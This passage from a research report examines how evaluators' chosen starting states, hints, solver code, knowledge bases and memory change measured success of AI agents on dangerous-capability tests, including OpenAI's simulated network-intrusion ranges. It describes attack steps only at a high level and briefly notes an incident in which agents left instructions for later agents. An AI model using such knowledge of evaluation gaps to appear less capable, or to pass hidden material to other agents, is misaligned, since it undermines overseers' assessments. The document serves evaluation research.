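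For each task, the researchers ran the agent 100 times from beginning to end and 100 times on each milestone. They used the same prompts in both conditions and required the agent to submit an answer at each milestone. Trials of later milestones were own-state starts, in which the researchers randomly picked a run that had passed the previous milestone, restored its transcript, and let the agent continue with the messages remaining from its limit of 30. A fresh allowance at every milestone would have made the later steps easier than they are in a full run.

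They then graded the full runs in two ways. Strict grading required a correct answer to every milestone, in order, and a correct final answer. Outcome grading required only a correct final answer. The table shows both results next to the milestone estimate and the upper limit of its interval.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
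| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
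| Double then double | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

The milestone method worked well with strict grading, where the rate from full runs fell outside the interval for only one task, the agent script. With outcome grading, it fell outside for seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone estimate was too low every time. Some of these misses are small. For the Collatz sequence, the full-run rate was 76% and the interval's upper limit was 75.3%, a difference too small to establish with 100 runs. But sampling error can't plausibly explain the scavenger hunt, where the estimate was 39.2% and the agent got the right final answer in 79% of runs.

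Højmark and colleagues attribute the underestimate to routes that the milestones excluded. The data support this, because both gradings apply to the same full runs. In the scavenger hunt, 79 runs ended with the right answer, but only 46 of them had every milestone right and in order, so the milestone method could not count the other 33 as successes.

This could happen in several ways. In one task, an agent that had failed the earlier milestones could still guess the next answer from twelve options. In another, the researchers expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Sometimes the agent had done the step but submitted its answer with the wrong syntax, so part of the gap comes from how the agent reported its work. In none of these cases did the agent lack a tool or note that it would have made for itself. The experiment therefore provides no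 evidence that testing from a supplied start underestimates agents by removing such aids. It couldn't easily have provided any, because the later trials began from the agent's own states and kept whatever the agent had produced.

The good agreement under strict grading supports starting from states the agent reached itself, at least on short tasks in which it has little chance to build anything. It doesn't support starting from golden solutions, because the later trials behind those estimates began from the agent's own runs. In initial experiments, the researchers found that golden solutions could raise or lower the estimate.

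### One task from two different starts

The agent script task, the one exception under strict grading, most closely matches the concern about supplied starts. GPT-3.5-turbo had to modify a simple program, run it, and then modify it again based on the output, so the later steps used the program left by the first.

Seven of the 100 trials passed the first milestone, and the researchers judged all seven solutions to be poor. When they started the second milestone from these solutions, they estimated an overall success rate of 0.1%, compared with a strict full-run rate of 1%. Starting from a golden solution instead raised the estimate to 4.3%.

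The first-step rate was about 7% in both calculations, so the difference must come almost entirely from the second step. Dividing each overall rate by 7% implies that the agent completed the second step about 1% of the time from its own poor solutions and about 60% of the time from the human's good one. Like the expert's script in the invented example, the supplied start therefore made the agent look more capable than the full runs did.

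However, the "true" rate of 1% is a weak standard for judging the two estimates because it comes from one success in 100 runs. An exact 95% confidence interval for that result is about 0.03% to 5.4%, which includes both estimates, 0.1% and 4.3%. Even if the real rate were only 0.3%, the upper limit of the own-state estimate, there would be a 26% chance of at least one success in 100 runs. The results on this task therefore show clearly that the choice of start can change the estimate more than fortyfold, but not which estimate was closer to the real rate.

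### Later tests of the starting state

More recent studies have compared starting states directly to test whether an agent's success at a step depends on what came before it. The same question applies to harm pathways, but these studies concern arithmetic and ordinary programming.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled of these tests in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. They scored a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

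At turn 100, accuracy was much higher after a fully correct history than after one containing errors, and it fell further as the share of errors increased. The task on that turn was equally simple in every case, so the history itself was affecting the model. An error-free transcript from an evaluator could therefore make a later step look easier than it would be after the agent's own work. But Sinha and colleagues found that thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were largely unaffected. Evaluators who test such models may have less reason to worry about old errors in the transcript, but they still have to worry about errors in files the agent may need to use.

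Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, compared the two kinds of start in software development. They reconstructed 98 milestones from the histories of seven open-source projects. In one condition, the agent began each milestone from the project's official code at that point, which amounts to a reference solution for all the previous work. In the other, it built on its own code from earlier milestones. The score combined how much of the required functionality the agent added with how well it avoided breaking existing features.

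Scores were above 80% when the agent started from the official code and at most 38% when it started from its own. On scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. As a forecast of continuous work, the isolated scores would be a large overestimate, which is the opposite of the error caused by the missing script.

These figures don't belong in the product formula, however, because the formula uses the success rate for a later step given that the agent completed the earlier ones. In the continuous condition, agents moved on to later milestones even when their earlier work failed its tests, and no agent fully completed more than about 13% of milestones. Most of the later work therefore began from code that was already broken. The comparison combines the ordinary mess left by successful work with the damage left by failure, and only the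 first should affect the later-step rate.

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and the hidden tests the same and changed only the starting state. They collected 198 states in which an earlier agent had declared its work complete although some tests still failed. Five recent models then attempted each task twice, once from the original clean state and once from the earlier agent's unfinished work, without being told that anything was wrong with it.

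Starting with more of the work already done made the models less successful. Their success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE, a set of tasks on code repositories, even though the typical inherited state there already passed 98.4% of the tests. Rates fell by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench, where the agent works on a whole machine. Li and colleagues found that models tended to accept the inherited work instead of checking it against the request. In one case, an agent looked over the existing changes, ran the project's own tests and submitted without editing a file, which left 11 hidden tests failing that it had passed from a clean start.

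These states also differ from a successfully completed earlier step because they contain another agent's failed attempt at the same task. Li and colleagues kept only attempts that still failed the hidden tests. The size of the drop therefore doesn't carry over to a harm pathway. But an evaluator of a harm pathway still can't assume that supplying more work always makes a test easier, because a start can contain more real progress and give a lower success rate.

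The ranking of the models on DeepSWE also reversed between the two starts. Evaluators often use a fixed start because it allows a fair comparison. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), for example, gives every model the same history and handoff point. That is a sensible way to compare how models continue from that state, but Li and colleagues' result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that the same model would do best from another start.

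### When every trial fails

Dangerous-capability tests often produce no successes, and a developer making an inability argument would like to conclude from this that the agent is very unlikely to complete the pathway. But how often a test produces no successes depends heavily on the starting point. In the web-service example, ten trials of step two from a bare account would all fail about 35% of the time. If each trial instead began from a fresh state that the agent had reached itself, all ten would fail only about 3% of the time.

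Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues examined what can be inferred from a record of this kind. Their example is from a 2024 study by Phuong's team, in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini Ultra attempted a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong's team put an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete attempt would succeed.

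An agent in the world may get more than one attempt, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many it could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. They counted each try at a single milestone as one attempt and used a confidence level of 97.5%. The same forty failures support a limit of 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed. Testing milestones separately does not measure how much progress an agent keeps after a failure.

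Both figures depend on what the paper calls the transport assumption. It requires the success rate from each prepared state to be at least as high as the rate from any state the agent would reach in deployment, whatever had happened before. An inability argument therefore needs a start at least as favourable as any the agent would have, even if it doesn't match the true average. Unlike the bare account, the expert's script meets this standard in the invented example, because no state has a success rate above 60%.

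The milestone tests do not check this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues list several ways it could fail, including prepared states that differ from those reached in deployment and agents that improve from one attempt to the next. An agent that saved a working script or a note about its last mistake might have a higher chance of success on a later attempt than any the evaluator measured.

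## How much do supplied access, hints and code change a result?

An evaluator might add material such as a plan or working code to a supplied start to make it favourable enough for an inability argument, but this only works if the additions help the agent. Researchers have tested this by keeping the task the same and changing what the agent receives.

### OpenAI's three configurations

OpenAI (2025) ran a simple version of this experiment and reported it in the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, the document describing how it tested them. Much stronger models have appeared since the card was published in April 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but few developers have compared different amounts of help so directly.

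OpenAI built two simulated networks. In the first, which imitated a small online retailer, the agent started with a foothold on one machine and had to reach sensitive data in the company's cloud storage. To get there, it had to find an administrator's password, log in to the web shop, get the shop's server to run the agent's code, and use the cloud credentials stored on that server. The second network had only two machines, and the agent had to move from one to the other and gain administrator rights. OpenAI acknowledged that the weaknesses in this smaller network were unrealistic, but included it because models that failed the retailer scenario might still solve it.

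The agent attempted each scenario in three configurations:

- Normal: the agent received the goal and an SSH key, a file that lets it log in to a machine remotely.
- With hints: OpenAI added a rough plan for reaching the goal.
- With solver code: OpenAI added part of a program that solves the scenario.

OpenAI describes these as tests of end-to-end operations, but the agent starts with a foothold, as in AISI's ranges, and works from a machine with common attack tools installed. The three configurations therefore hold access and general tools constant and vary the additional knowledge and code the agent receives.

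OpenAI ran 30 trials per configuration on the retailer network and 16 on the smaller one. It scored the first two configurations by pass@12, the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts, and the solver-code configuration by pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt.

| Scenario | Goal and key only | Rough plan added | Partial solver code added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online retailer (30 trials per configuration) | No model solved it | No model solved it | o3 and o4-mini solved it |
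| Two machines (16 trials per configuration) | No model solved it | No model solved it | o3, o4-mini, o1 and o3-mini solved it |

The code clearly helped, since the models scored zero without it on the more lenient metric, and o3 and o4-mini did well with it on the stricter one. But subtracting one configuration's score from another's would not give the size of the effect, because the metrics differ.

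The zeros are weaker evidence of inability than they may look. If all 30 trials fail, the true success rate per attempt could be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), which gives a pass@12 of about 70%. For 16 failures, the limit is 17%, which gives a pass@12 of about 89%. These limits apply to one version of one model. On the retailer network, OpenAI also tested versions with and without web browsing and versions that don't refuse harmful requests. All of them failed without the code, so the combined evidence is stronger.

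### What the milestones added

The hints made no difference to final success, but they helped the agents a lot in reaching the intermediate milestones that OpenAI also checked. On the retailer network, the models did not get very far with only the goal and the key. With the rough plan, o3 and o4-mini got considerably further, but got stuck trying to make the web server run their code. The solver code got them past that step.

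This pattern fits OpenAI's account of why the scenario was hard. Each step relied on known techniques that a model should sometimes manage in isolation, and o3 solved 59% of a separate set of professional-level hacking challenges when given twelve attempts at each. On the retailer network, though, the agent also had to find the weaknesses, work out the right order of steps, and carry out each attack against real software. The hints dealt with the first two difficulties by naming the relevant parts of the network and giving a rough order, but the agent still had to carry out the attacks.

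Under the product formula, a hint can be useful and still leave the final score at zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hint raises an agent's success rate on each of two early steps from 20% to 80%. The agent then completes both steps in 64% of runs instead of 4%. But if it almost never completes the third step, its success rate over the whole scenario is close to zero with or without the hint. An evaluator who recorded only final success would wrongly conclude that the hint was useless.

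On the smaller network, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone without help. Its only failure was that it didn't carry out the last attack properly. Starting the test at that last step would probably have revealed the same weakness with far less work.

The milestone results are less precise than the final scores. OpenAI identified milestones from the record of each run, which is easy when the agent has to find a randomly generated password but harder when it has to get a server to run its code. OpenAI left some hard-to-measure milestones out of its analysis and called the results only a rough measure of progress.

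### Solver code that models did not read properly

How much the solver code helped depended on both the model and the task. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini failed on the retailer network even with the code, and OpenAI reports that these older models did not always read it properly. On the smaller network, o1 and o3-mini succeeded with solver code, which OpenAI attributes to the narrower scope and simpler attacks.

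The older models' failures also show that the retailer code was not a complete solution that any model could run. OpenAI credits the success of o3 and o4-mini to better tool use and instruction-following. These newer models kept to the objective more readily and could run complicated commands through the SSH connection into the range. The test setup required them to use that connection. An agent that had broken in by itself might have had an easier or harder way to send commands.

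Success with solver code shows that a model can understand part of someone else's solution, adapt it and finish the job, but not that it could have written that part itself. OpenAI cited the models' dependence on the code when it judged that neither model posed a high risk of autonomous operations. How realistic it is to supply the code depends on the attacker, as with the model weights in Palisade's test.

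Failure with solver code is harder to interpret. It can be strong evidence for an inability argument, because the agent failed despite a very favourable start, but the start was much less favourable if the agent never properly read the code. Before counting such a failure as evidence, an evaluator should check the transcript to confirm that the agent opened the code, understood it and tried to use it.

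### Later models on OpenAI's ranges

In 2025 OpenAI expected its next models to do better on these two scenarios and had begun to build harder ones. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity at launch. GPT-5.3-Codex reportedly passed 80% of attempts across OpenAI's cyber range scenarios, compared with 60% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The set of scenarios has probably changed since 2025, so we can't treat these rates as scores on the retailer network.

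A high pass rate on one developer's ranges may not carry over to another set of scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the same GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 53% and 86% on three groups of separate tasks but completed none of the long scenarios in CyScenarioBench. The developer's ranges and CyScenarioBench presumably differ in length, difficulty and what they supply, and the scores alone don't show which of these differences caused the gap.

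OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not autonomously attack hardened targets from start to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged a 27% success rate on Irregular's scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, averaged 59% and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The two models differed less on Irregular's single tasks, where both did well.

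The newer models need less help, so o3's dependence on solver code doesn't show what they can do without such code. The effect of a hint or piece of code will also change from one generation to the next. A model that fails every scenario may be unable to use the help, and one that already completes most scenarios has little room to improve.

### What happened when researchers took the knowledge base away

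OpenAI wrote its hints and solver code for specific scenarios. Evaluators and developers often supply more general help instead, and Peng, Li and colleagues tested whether it works in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026). They compared 13 open-source frameworks for automated penetration testing, which simulates attacks with the system owner's permission. A framework is the software around the language model that handles its planning, memory and tools. They also tested two baselines, which were ordinary AI coding agents with a simple prompt and a terminal.

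Each framework attempted 22 web-security challenges twice. A success earned two, three or five points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130 across the 44 attempts. In the main comparison, every framework used DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. More than 15 people with cybersecurity backgrounds then spent over four months reading more than 1,500 logs from the experiments.

Six of the frameworks came with a knowledge base, a collection of reference material, such as attack techniques, that the agent can consult. Peng and colleagues removed it from each and reran the challenges. The last column of the table converts the points at each difficulty level into a number of successful attempts.

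| Framework | Score with knowledge base | Score without it | Change in successes, out of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | +7 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 | +2 |
| CyberStrike | 55 | 61 | +2 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | 0 |
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | −2 |
| XBow-Comp | 77 | 71 | −2 |

When a knowledge base was supplied, four scores rose and two fell. Peng and colleagues conclude that knowledge bases often reduce performance, but most of these changes are too small to support that by themselves. LuaN1ao's gain of seven points, for example, comes from one extra success on an easy challenge and one on a hard one. The scores do support the weaker claim that supplying a knowledge base brought no dependable benefit. Only Cruiser's score changed by a large amount, and the logs contain a plausible explanation.

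Cruiser's knowledge base contained examples of passwords. The agent relied on them too heavily, so it often got stuck at the login page before reaching the difficult part of the challenge. Without the examples, it experimented on its own and found the right username and password. The examples had narrowed the agent's search in the wrong direction, even though they weren't false.

In most of the other frameworks whose lookups Peng and colleagues counted, the agents didn't often consult the material. LuaN1ao's agent completed a lookup in 22 of its 44 logs, and lookups never made up more than 1.8% of its tool calls in any single log. Cruiser's agent completed a lookup in only nine logs. A knowledge base can hardly improve an agent's score if the agent never opens it, though even a few lookups can still matter if they come early and set the agent on the wrong course.

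The retrieved material didn't always help. In one challenge, two frameworks retrieved information about a weakness in login tokens that was unrelated to the solution, and one pursued it for a long time before abandoning it. In another, the material covered the right type of weakness but not in enough detail, and as the agent's attempts failed, it gradually concluded that the weakness was of a different type. XBow-Comp's agent once retrieved two relevant pieces of information, tried the first without success, and never went back to the second.

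The clearest benefit came from CTFSOLVER, whose knowledge base included ready-made scripts for testing known vulnerabilities. The framework ran these scripts automatically on every page it found, so the model didn't have to decide whether to look anything up. The scripts reliably helped with one challenge that involved a publicly known flaw, and without them the framework failed both attempts at it. Those failures account for its whole four-point loss. OpenAI's solver code also fitted the target, but OpenAI's models had to read the code and work out how to use it.

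### More tools and stricter tools

Peng and colleagues also tested CyberStrike with two sets of tools. It scored 58 with 115 tools and 55 with 30. They attribute the difference, a single extra success in 44 attempts, to chance.

The agent scored similarly with both sets of tools but worked differently. With the larger set, it used specialised security tools more often as the challenges got harder, from about 20% of its calls on easy challenges to 41% on hard ones. With the smaller set, it wrote more of its own Python code instead, which rose from 11% of its calls on easy challenges to 29% on medium ones. The agent could therefore make up for some of the missing tools, but not on the hard challenges, where it failed every attempt with the smaller set and all but one with the larger.

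A large set of tools can also make the right one easier to overlook. On one challenge, the agent with 115 tools had one made for that specific weakness but never called it, and failed both attempts. With 30 tools, it solved the same challenge at least once.

A supplied tool can also hinder an agent that uses it. Tinyctfer, a framework built on the Claude Code coding agent, required the model to test each idea by writing and running a Python script, while the baseline built on Claude Code could run a short command and see the response immediately. On one challenge, Tinyctfer's scripts also reduced a detailed error message to a label that meant "blocked", so the agent lost information it needed for its next attempt. The baseline solved that challenge and scored higher overall. The two baselines scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the specially designed frameworks.

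Whether an agent used an aid also depended on the model. XBow-Comp lets its main agent hand part of a task to a helper agent with a separate context. In the comparison of different models, only Claude Opus 4.6 did so. On one hard challenge, the helper succeeded by working on a single weakness without the main agent's earlier attempts in its context. A researcher who had tested only the other models might have concluded that the helper was useless and removed it. The knowledge-base and tool-set results call for the same caution because they come from DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, and a stronger model might use the same material better.

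### Benchmarks that begin at a single stage

Peng and colleagues review benchmarks that test individual stages of an attack from a supplied start, though their own challenges had no intermediate starting point. One Linux benchmark has 13 environments in which the agent starts with an ordinary user's access and has to gain administrator rights. PentestEval covers several stages, with 346 tasks across 12 scenarios.

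Peng and colleagues think benchmarks that isolate a stage of an attack are good for finding where an agent gets stuck. But they object that the starting state is a person's idealised assumption about what the earlier stages would have produced, and that the agent lacks information it would have picked up in those stages. They therefore argue that the results can't show whether an agent could plan and complete a whole attack without a preset start.

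Peng and colleagues make this argument about test design without measuring how large the effect is. They didn't compare an agent's score from a preset state with its score after completing the earlier stages itself. They also don't establish whether a preset start makes the score too low or too high, so evaluators have a reason to be cautious but can't correct scores for the effect.

### Measuring what an artifact does

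A supplied artifact can let a model complete a step it otherwise couldn't, as the solver code did for o3 and o4-mini. It can also go unused or mislead the agent. An evaluator can't reliably tell in advance which will happen, so measuring the effect requires running the same model on the same task with and without the artifact, under the same scoring rule.

Such a comparison may need many more runs than evaluators usually do. With 44 attempts per condition and a success rate near 50%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of about 20 percentage points. Most of the knowledge-base results changed by less than 5 points, and even Cruiser's changed by only 16. This calculation is somewhat too strict for Peng and colleagues' experiment, because both conditions used the same challenges, which cancels out some of the variation. But an evaluator would need roughly 390 independent runs per condition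 to reliably detect a true difference of 10 points.

The evaluator also needs to know how often the agent used the artifact. If having it available changes nothing until the agent opens it, then:

average effect of supplying it = share of runs in which the agent uses it × average effect in those runs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of notes raises the success rate by 30 percentage points when the agent reads them, but the agent reads them in only one run in five. Supplying the notes then raises the average by 6 points, which would take more than a thousand runs per condition to detect reliably. A smaller experiment would probably find no clear effect, and the evaluator might dismiss notes that are very useful to any agent that reads them.

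The transcripts show how often the agent read the notes, but comparing runs in which it did and didn't read them can be misleading. An agent may look for help mainly when it is stuck, so runs with a lookup could fail more often even if the notes helped. A fairer test would add a condition in which the evaluator puts the notes in the prompt in every run.

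## What does an agent carry forward from the earlier steps?

An agent that did the earlier steps itself could arrive with reusable code, written notes, knowledge of the environment, and the results of choices it made to suit its later plan. A saved starting state keeps only those that the evaluator saved. Any notes or code the evaluator adds to a supplied start stand in for what the agent might have brought.

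A model's context is the text it can read when it produces its next action, such as its instructions, the commands so far and their output. In-context learning means getting better at a task by using information in the context, without changing the model's weights. The improvement lasts only while that information stays in the context. Persistent memory is information that an agent stores outside the context, for example in a file or database, and can retrieve later.

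### Four kinds of carry-over

Reusable code saves an agent from writing and testing the same thing again. It can also prevent failures, as the monitoring script does in the web-service example. A file snapshot (a copy of a machine's files at one moment) keeps the script but not the running program. An evaluator who restores only the files must then restart the script or rely on the agent to find it.

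Notes let an agent recover facts and plans that are no longer in its context. If the agent writes down that the server reboots every night, it can still use that fact days later. A snapshot preserves the note if the snapshot covers the place where the agent stores it, but some agent software keeps its memory in a separate database, which the snapshot may miss.

Knowledge in the context includes which commands work on this machine, how the server responds and what has already failed. Failures are especially easy to lose because they often leave nothing behind. A rejected login, for example, doesn't change the agent's own files. Peng and colleagues object that agents lack information when a test isolates one stage of an attack, and this knowledge is a large part of what is missing.

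An agent can also make an early choice with a later step in mind. For example, if one of two hosting companies shuts down any program after 24 hours, an agent that knows it must keep a service running for a week has a reason to open its account with the other. An evaluator who supplies an account without considering the later step might choose the wrong company. A snapshot of the agent's own account keeps its choice but may not keep the reason, and an agent that doesn't know the reason might undo the choice.

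| What the agent carries | Kept by a file snapshot? | Transcript needed? | After the context is cleared or summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable code | Yes, but not as a running program | No, though it explains what the code is for | Remains, but the agent may have to find it again |
| Notes and persistent memory | Yes, if the snapshot covers where they are stored | No | Remain |
| Knowledge held in the context | No, apart from traces in logs | Yes | Lost if cleared, partly lost if summarised |
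| Choices made to suit a later plan | Usually the result, but not the reason | Only for the reason | The result remains, but the reason may be lost |

*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, keeps all four by never resetting anything. An agent builds a software feature in stages, within one session and one workspace. Each stage starts from the code the agent has just produced, even if that code failed the previous stage's hidden tests. But the benchmark hides the specifications of future stages, so the agent can only guess what to prepare for. An agent that knows the final goal of a harm pathway from the start has more opportunity to plan ahead, so even this design may miss some of the benefit of early choices.

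Agents leave material for later use. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the research non-profit METR counted over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents exchanged during an OpenAI evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent that left instructions and artifacts which later agents found and used. These observations don't show how much the material helped.

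### The same files, with and without the transcript

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured what a transcript adds to a file snapshot. They interrupted an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on 75 programming tasks, stopping it at up to three points per task, such as after its first edit or first test result. This gave them 181 saved states. A new agent then continued from each state under four conditions: with the files alone, with the files and the full transcript, and with the files and each of two kinds of notes based on the transcript.

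| Model that continued the work | Solved with files only | Solved with files and transcript | Median events, files only | Median events, files and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4% | 52.5% | 99 | 41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5% | 49.2% | 49 | 21 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 34.3% | 49.2% | 175 | 73 |

The transcript improved the success rate for all three models, but it had a larger and more consistent effect on the amount of work. Without it, agents reread files, repeated tests and tried to work out why the earlier agent had changed something. The transcript made the opening prompt about twelve times longer but roughly halved the total tokens the models read over the run.

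The Qwen row is the most relevant to an own-state start, because the same model did the work before and after the interruption. Its score fell by about 6 percentage points without the transcript. The size of that drop probably depends on how generous the limits are. An agent that needs 99 events instead of 41 is more likely to run out of budget, so a tight limit could cause more failures.

The average also includes 61 easy cases, out of 181 saved states, in which the earlier agent had already solved the task and the new one only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 states that still needed work, agents given only the files finished 14% to 24% of the tasks, depending on the model. With the best form of added context for each model, they finished 24% to 28%.

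Knowing what had failed seems to have been especially useful. KC and Budathoki found some of the largest gains at the 31 points where the earlier agent had failed a test and begun to respond. Added context raised the solved rate there by up to 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral. These gains are only four and six tasks, so their exact size is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that the files show the latest edit but not which test failed or what the agent was trying to fix.

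A record of failure is probably more useful when the agent can recognise it as a failure. This may explain why errors in the history made models less accurate in the arithmetic experiment by Sinha and colleagues, where the wrong answers appeared as ordinary past answers. A programming transcript, by contrast, often includes the test result that exposes the mistake, and KC and Budathoki also told the new agents to check the history before relying on it.

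These results don't show how large the effect would be in a harm pathway. The saved states contained half-finished edits that the new agent had to interpret, while an evaluator can supply a tidy state that needs less explanation. The three models are also fairly small, and a stronger model might reconstruct the missing information more easily.

### Memory kept and removed

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested memory more directly, using 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In each world, the agent reads a screen, types actions and tries to work out the rules. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops play, and the agent scores from 0 to 5 for how far it got. The layout and starting values change between attempts but the rules don't, so memorising a successful sequence of moves is almost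 useless.

Liu compared agents under four conditions. In the first, an agent started with no history. In the second, an agent made eight attempts in a row and kept its full history. In the third, eight agents made one attempt each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. In the fourth, an agent received a correct statement of the rules, also within 300 characters. The table gives average scores, which cover only the last four attempts in the two conditions with eight.

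| Model | No history | Chain of 300-character notes | Full history | Correct rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 |

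Keeping the full history raised the average score by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Each score covers a single attempt with a limited number of moves, so extra attempts alone can't explain the increase. The agent must have learned something from its earlier attempts that helped with the current one. This in-context learning effect was large for the strongest models.

Every model did better with the correct rules than with its own history. An evaluator who knows exactly what a late step requires can therefore write a note that helps the agent more than its own experience would. Writing such a note is much easier for a small world with five to eight hidden facts than for a real network, where the evaluator may not know which details matter.

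Agents that worked from a chain of their own notes instead of the full history lost between 19% and 48% of the benefit the history gave them, depending on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol reached the goal in 74% of its later attempts with the full history and 57% with the notes.

Liu then looked for the source of the loss, using the ten worlds where each model had lost the most. In one new condition, a fresh agent received every screen and action from the earlier attempts, but not the earlier agent's reasoning. For GPT-6.1 Sol, fresh agents with this record scored 4.29, while the agent that had made all the attempts itself scored 4.24. With only ten worlds, the true difference could be about half a point in either direction, but there was no sign that an agent needed to make the attempts itself to score as well.

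That result supports restoring the full transcript in an own-state start, as Højmark and colleagues did. It suggests a new run can start with nearly everything the model had learned in the original run, even without its private reasoning. A transcript from a different model might work less well, but Liu's experiment didn't test that.

### When the agent summarises its own history

Long runs complicate this because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the context fills up, the agent's software often replaces older text with a summary, a process called compaction. Later, the software may have to summarise text that already contains a summary.

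Liu's chain of notes resembles this process, and most of the loss for the two strongest models came from rewriting the note repeatedly. On the ten worlds where its measured loss was largest, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 when each writer saw only the previous note and the latest attempt, and 3.47 when the writer could read the complete record, although the next agent still received only 300 characters. Selecting those worlds probably exaggerates the effect. Across all 56 worlds, access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that the model had lost.

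When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly, the next note also did 89% of the time, but when a note left a rule out, the next one added it only 14% of the time. Some rules become clear only after several attempts, and the early observations may look unimportant to the agent writing the note. If that agent leaves them out, a later agent can't combine them with its own. Asking the writer to record evidence or keep a list of open questions made little difference, but longer notes helped.

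An agent in an end-to-end run may therefore also have lost knowledge by the time it reaches the late step. An evaluator who restores the full transcript could give a new agent more information than the original still had. To reproduce the original agent's position, the evaluator needs to save its context at that step, including any summaries. The full transcript is better if the aim is to give the agent a favourable start.

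Persistent memory can reduce this loss, but only if the agent stores the right information and finds it again. In *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile phone tasks, researchers removed the long-term memory from the agent Agent-S2. This memory held tips and shortcuts from earlier sessions. The agent still had its short-term memory, which kept information within a session. The share of tasks it completed at least once in three attempts fell from 45% to 25%. That is a drop of eight tasks out of 40, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

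Adding a memory system isn't always better than leaving the history in the context. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 701 tasks, each with several sessions in which later work depended on earlier results. GPT-5-mini had an average success rate of 16% with its full history in the context, compared with 12% to 14% with five dedicated memory systems. With simpler systems that searched stored text for relevant passages, the rate was 17% to 20%.

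The result was different on the web-search tasks, where the history could exceed 120,000 tokens. GPT-5-mini solved 6% of these tasks with the full history and 24% with the best dedicated memory system. He and colleagues suggest that very long histories distract the model and keep early mistakes in view. They didn't test agents with no memory at all, so their results compare ways of storing information but don't measure how much memory helps overall.

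### Steps completed against tokens spent

An agent in a long run accumulates knowledge as it spends its budget, but a rising performance curve does not by itself show that the agent is learning. AISI publishes such curves for The Last Ones, its 32-step range. They show the average number of steps each model has completed after spending a given number of tokens, up to 100 million. AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that budget, especially for recent models.

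McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed curves for five models on the same range. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview, had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview probably had little room to improve because it was already completing most of the steps. In AISI's tests, that version finished the whole range in 6 of 10 attempts.

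A low token limit can therefore make a model look incapable of something it can do. For example, among AISI's shorter cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

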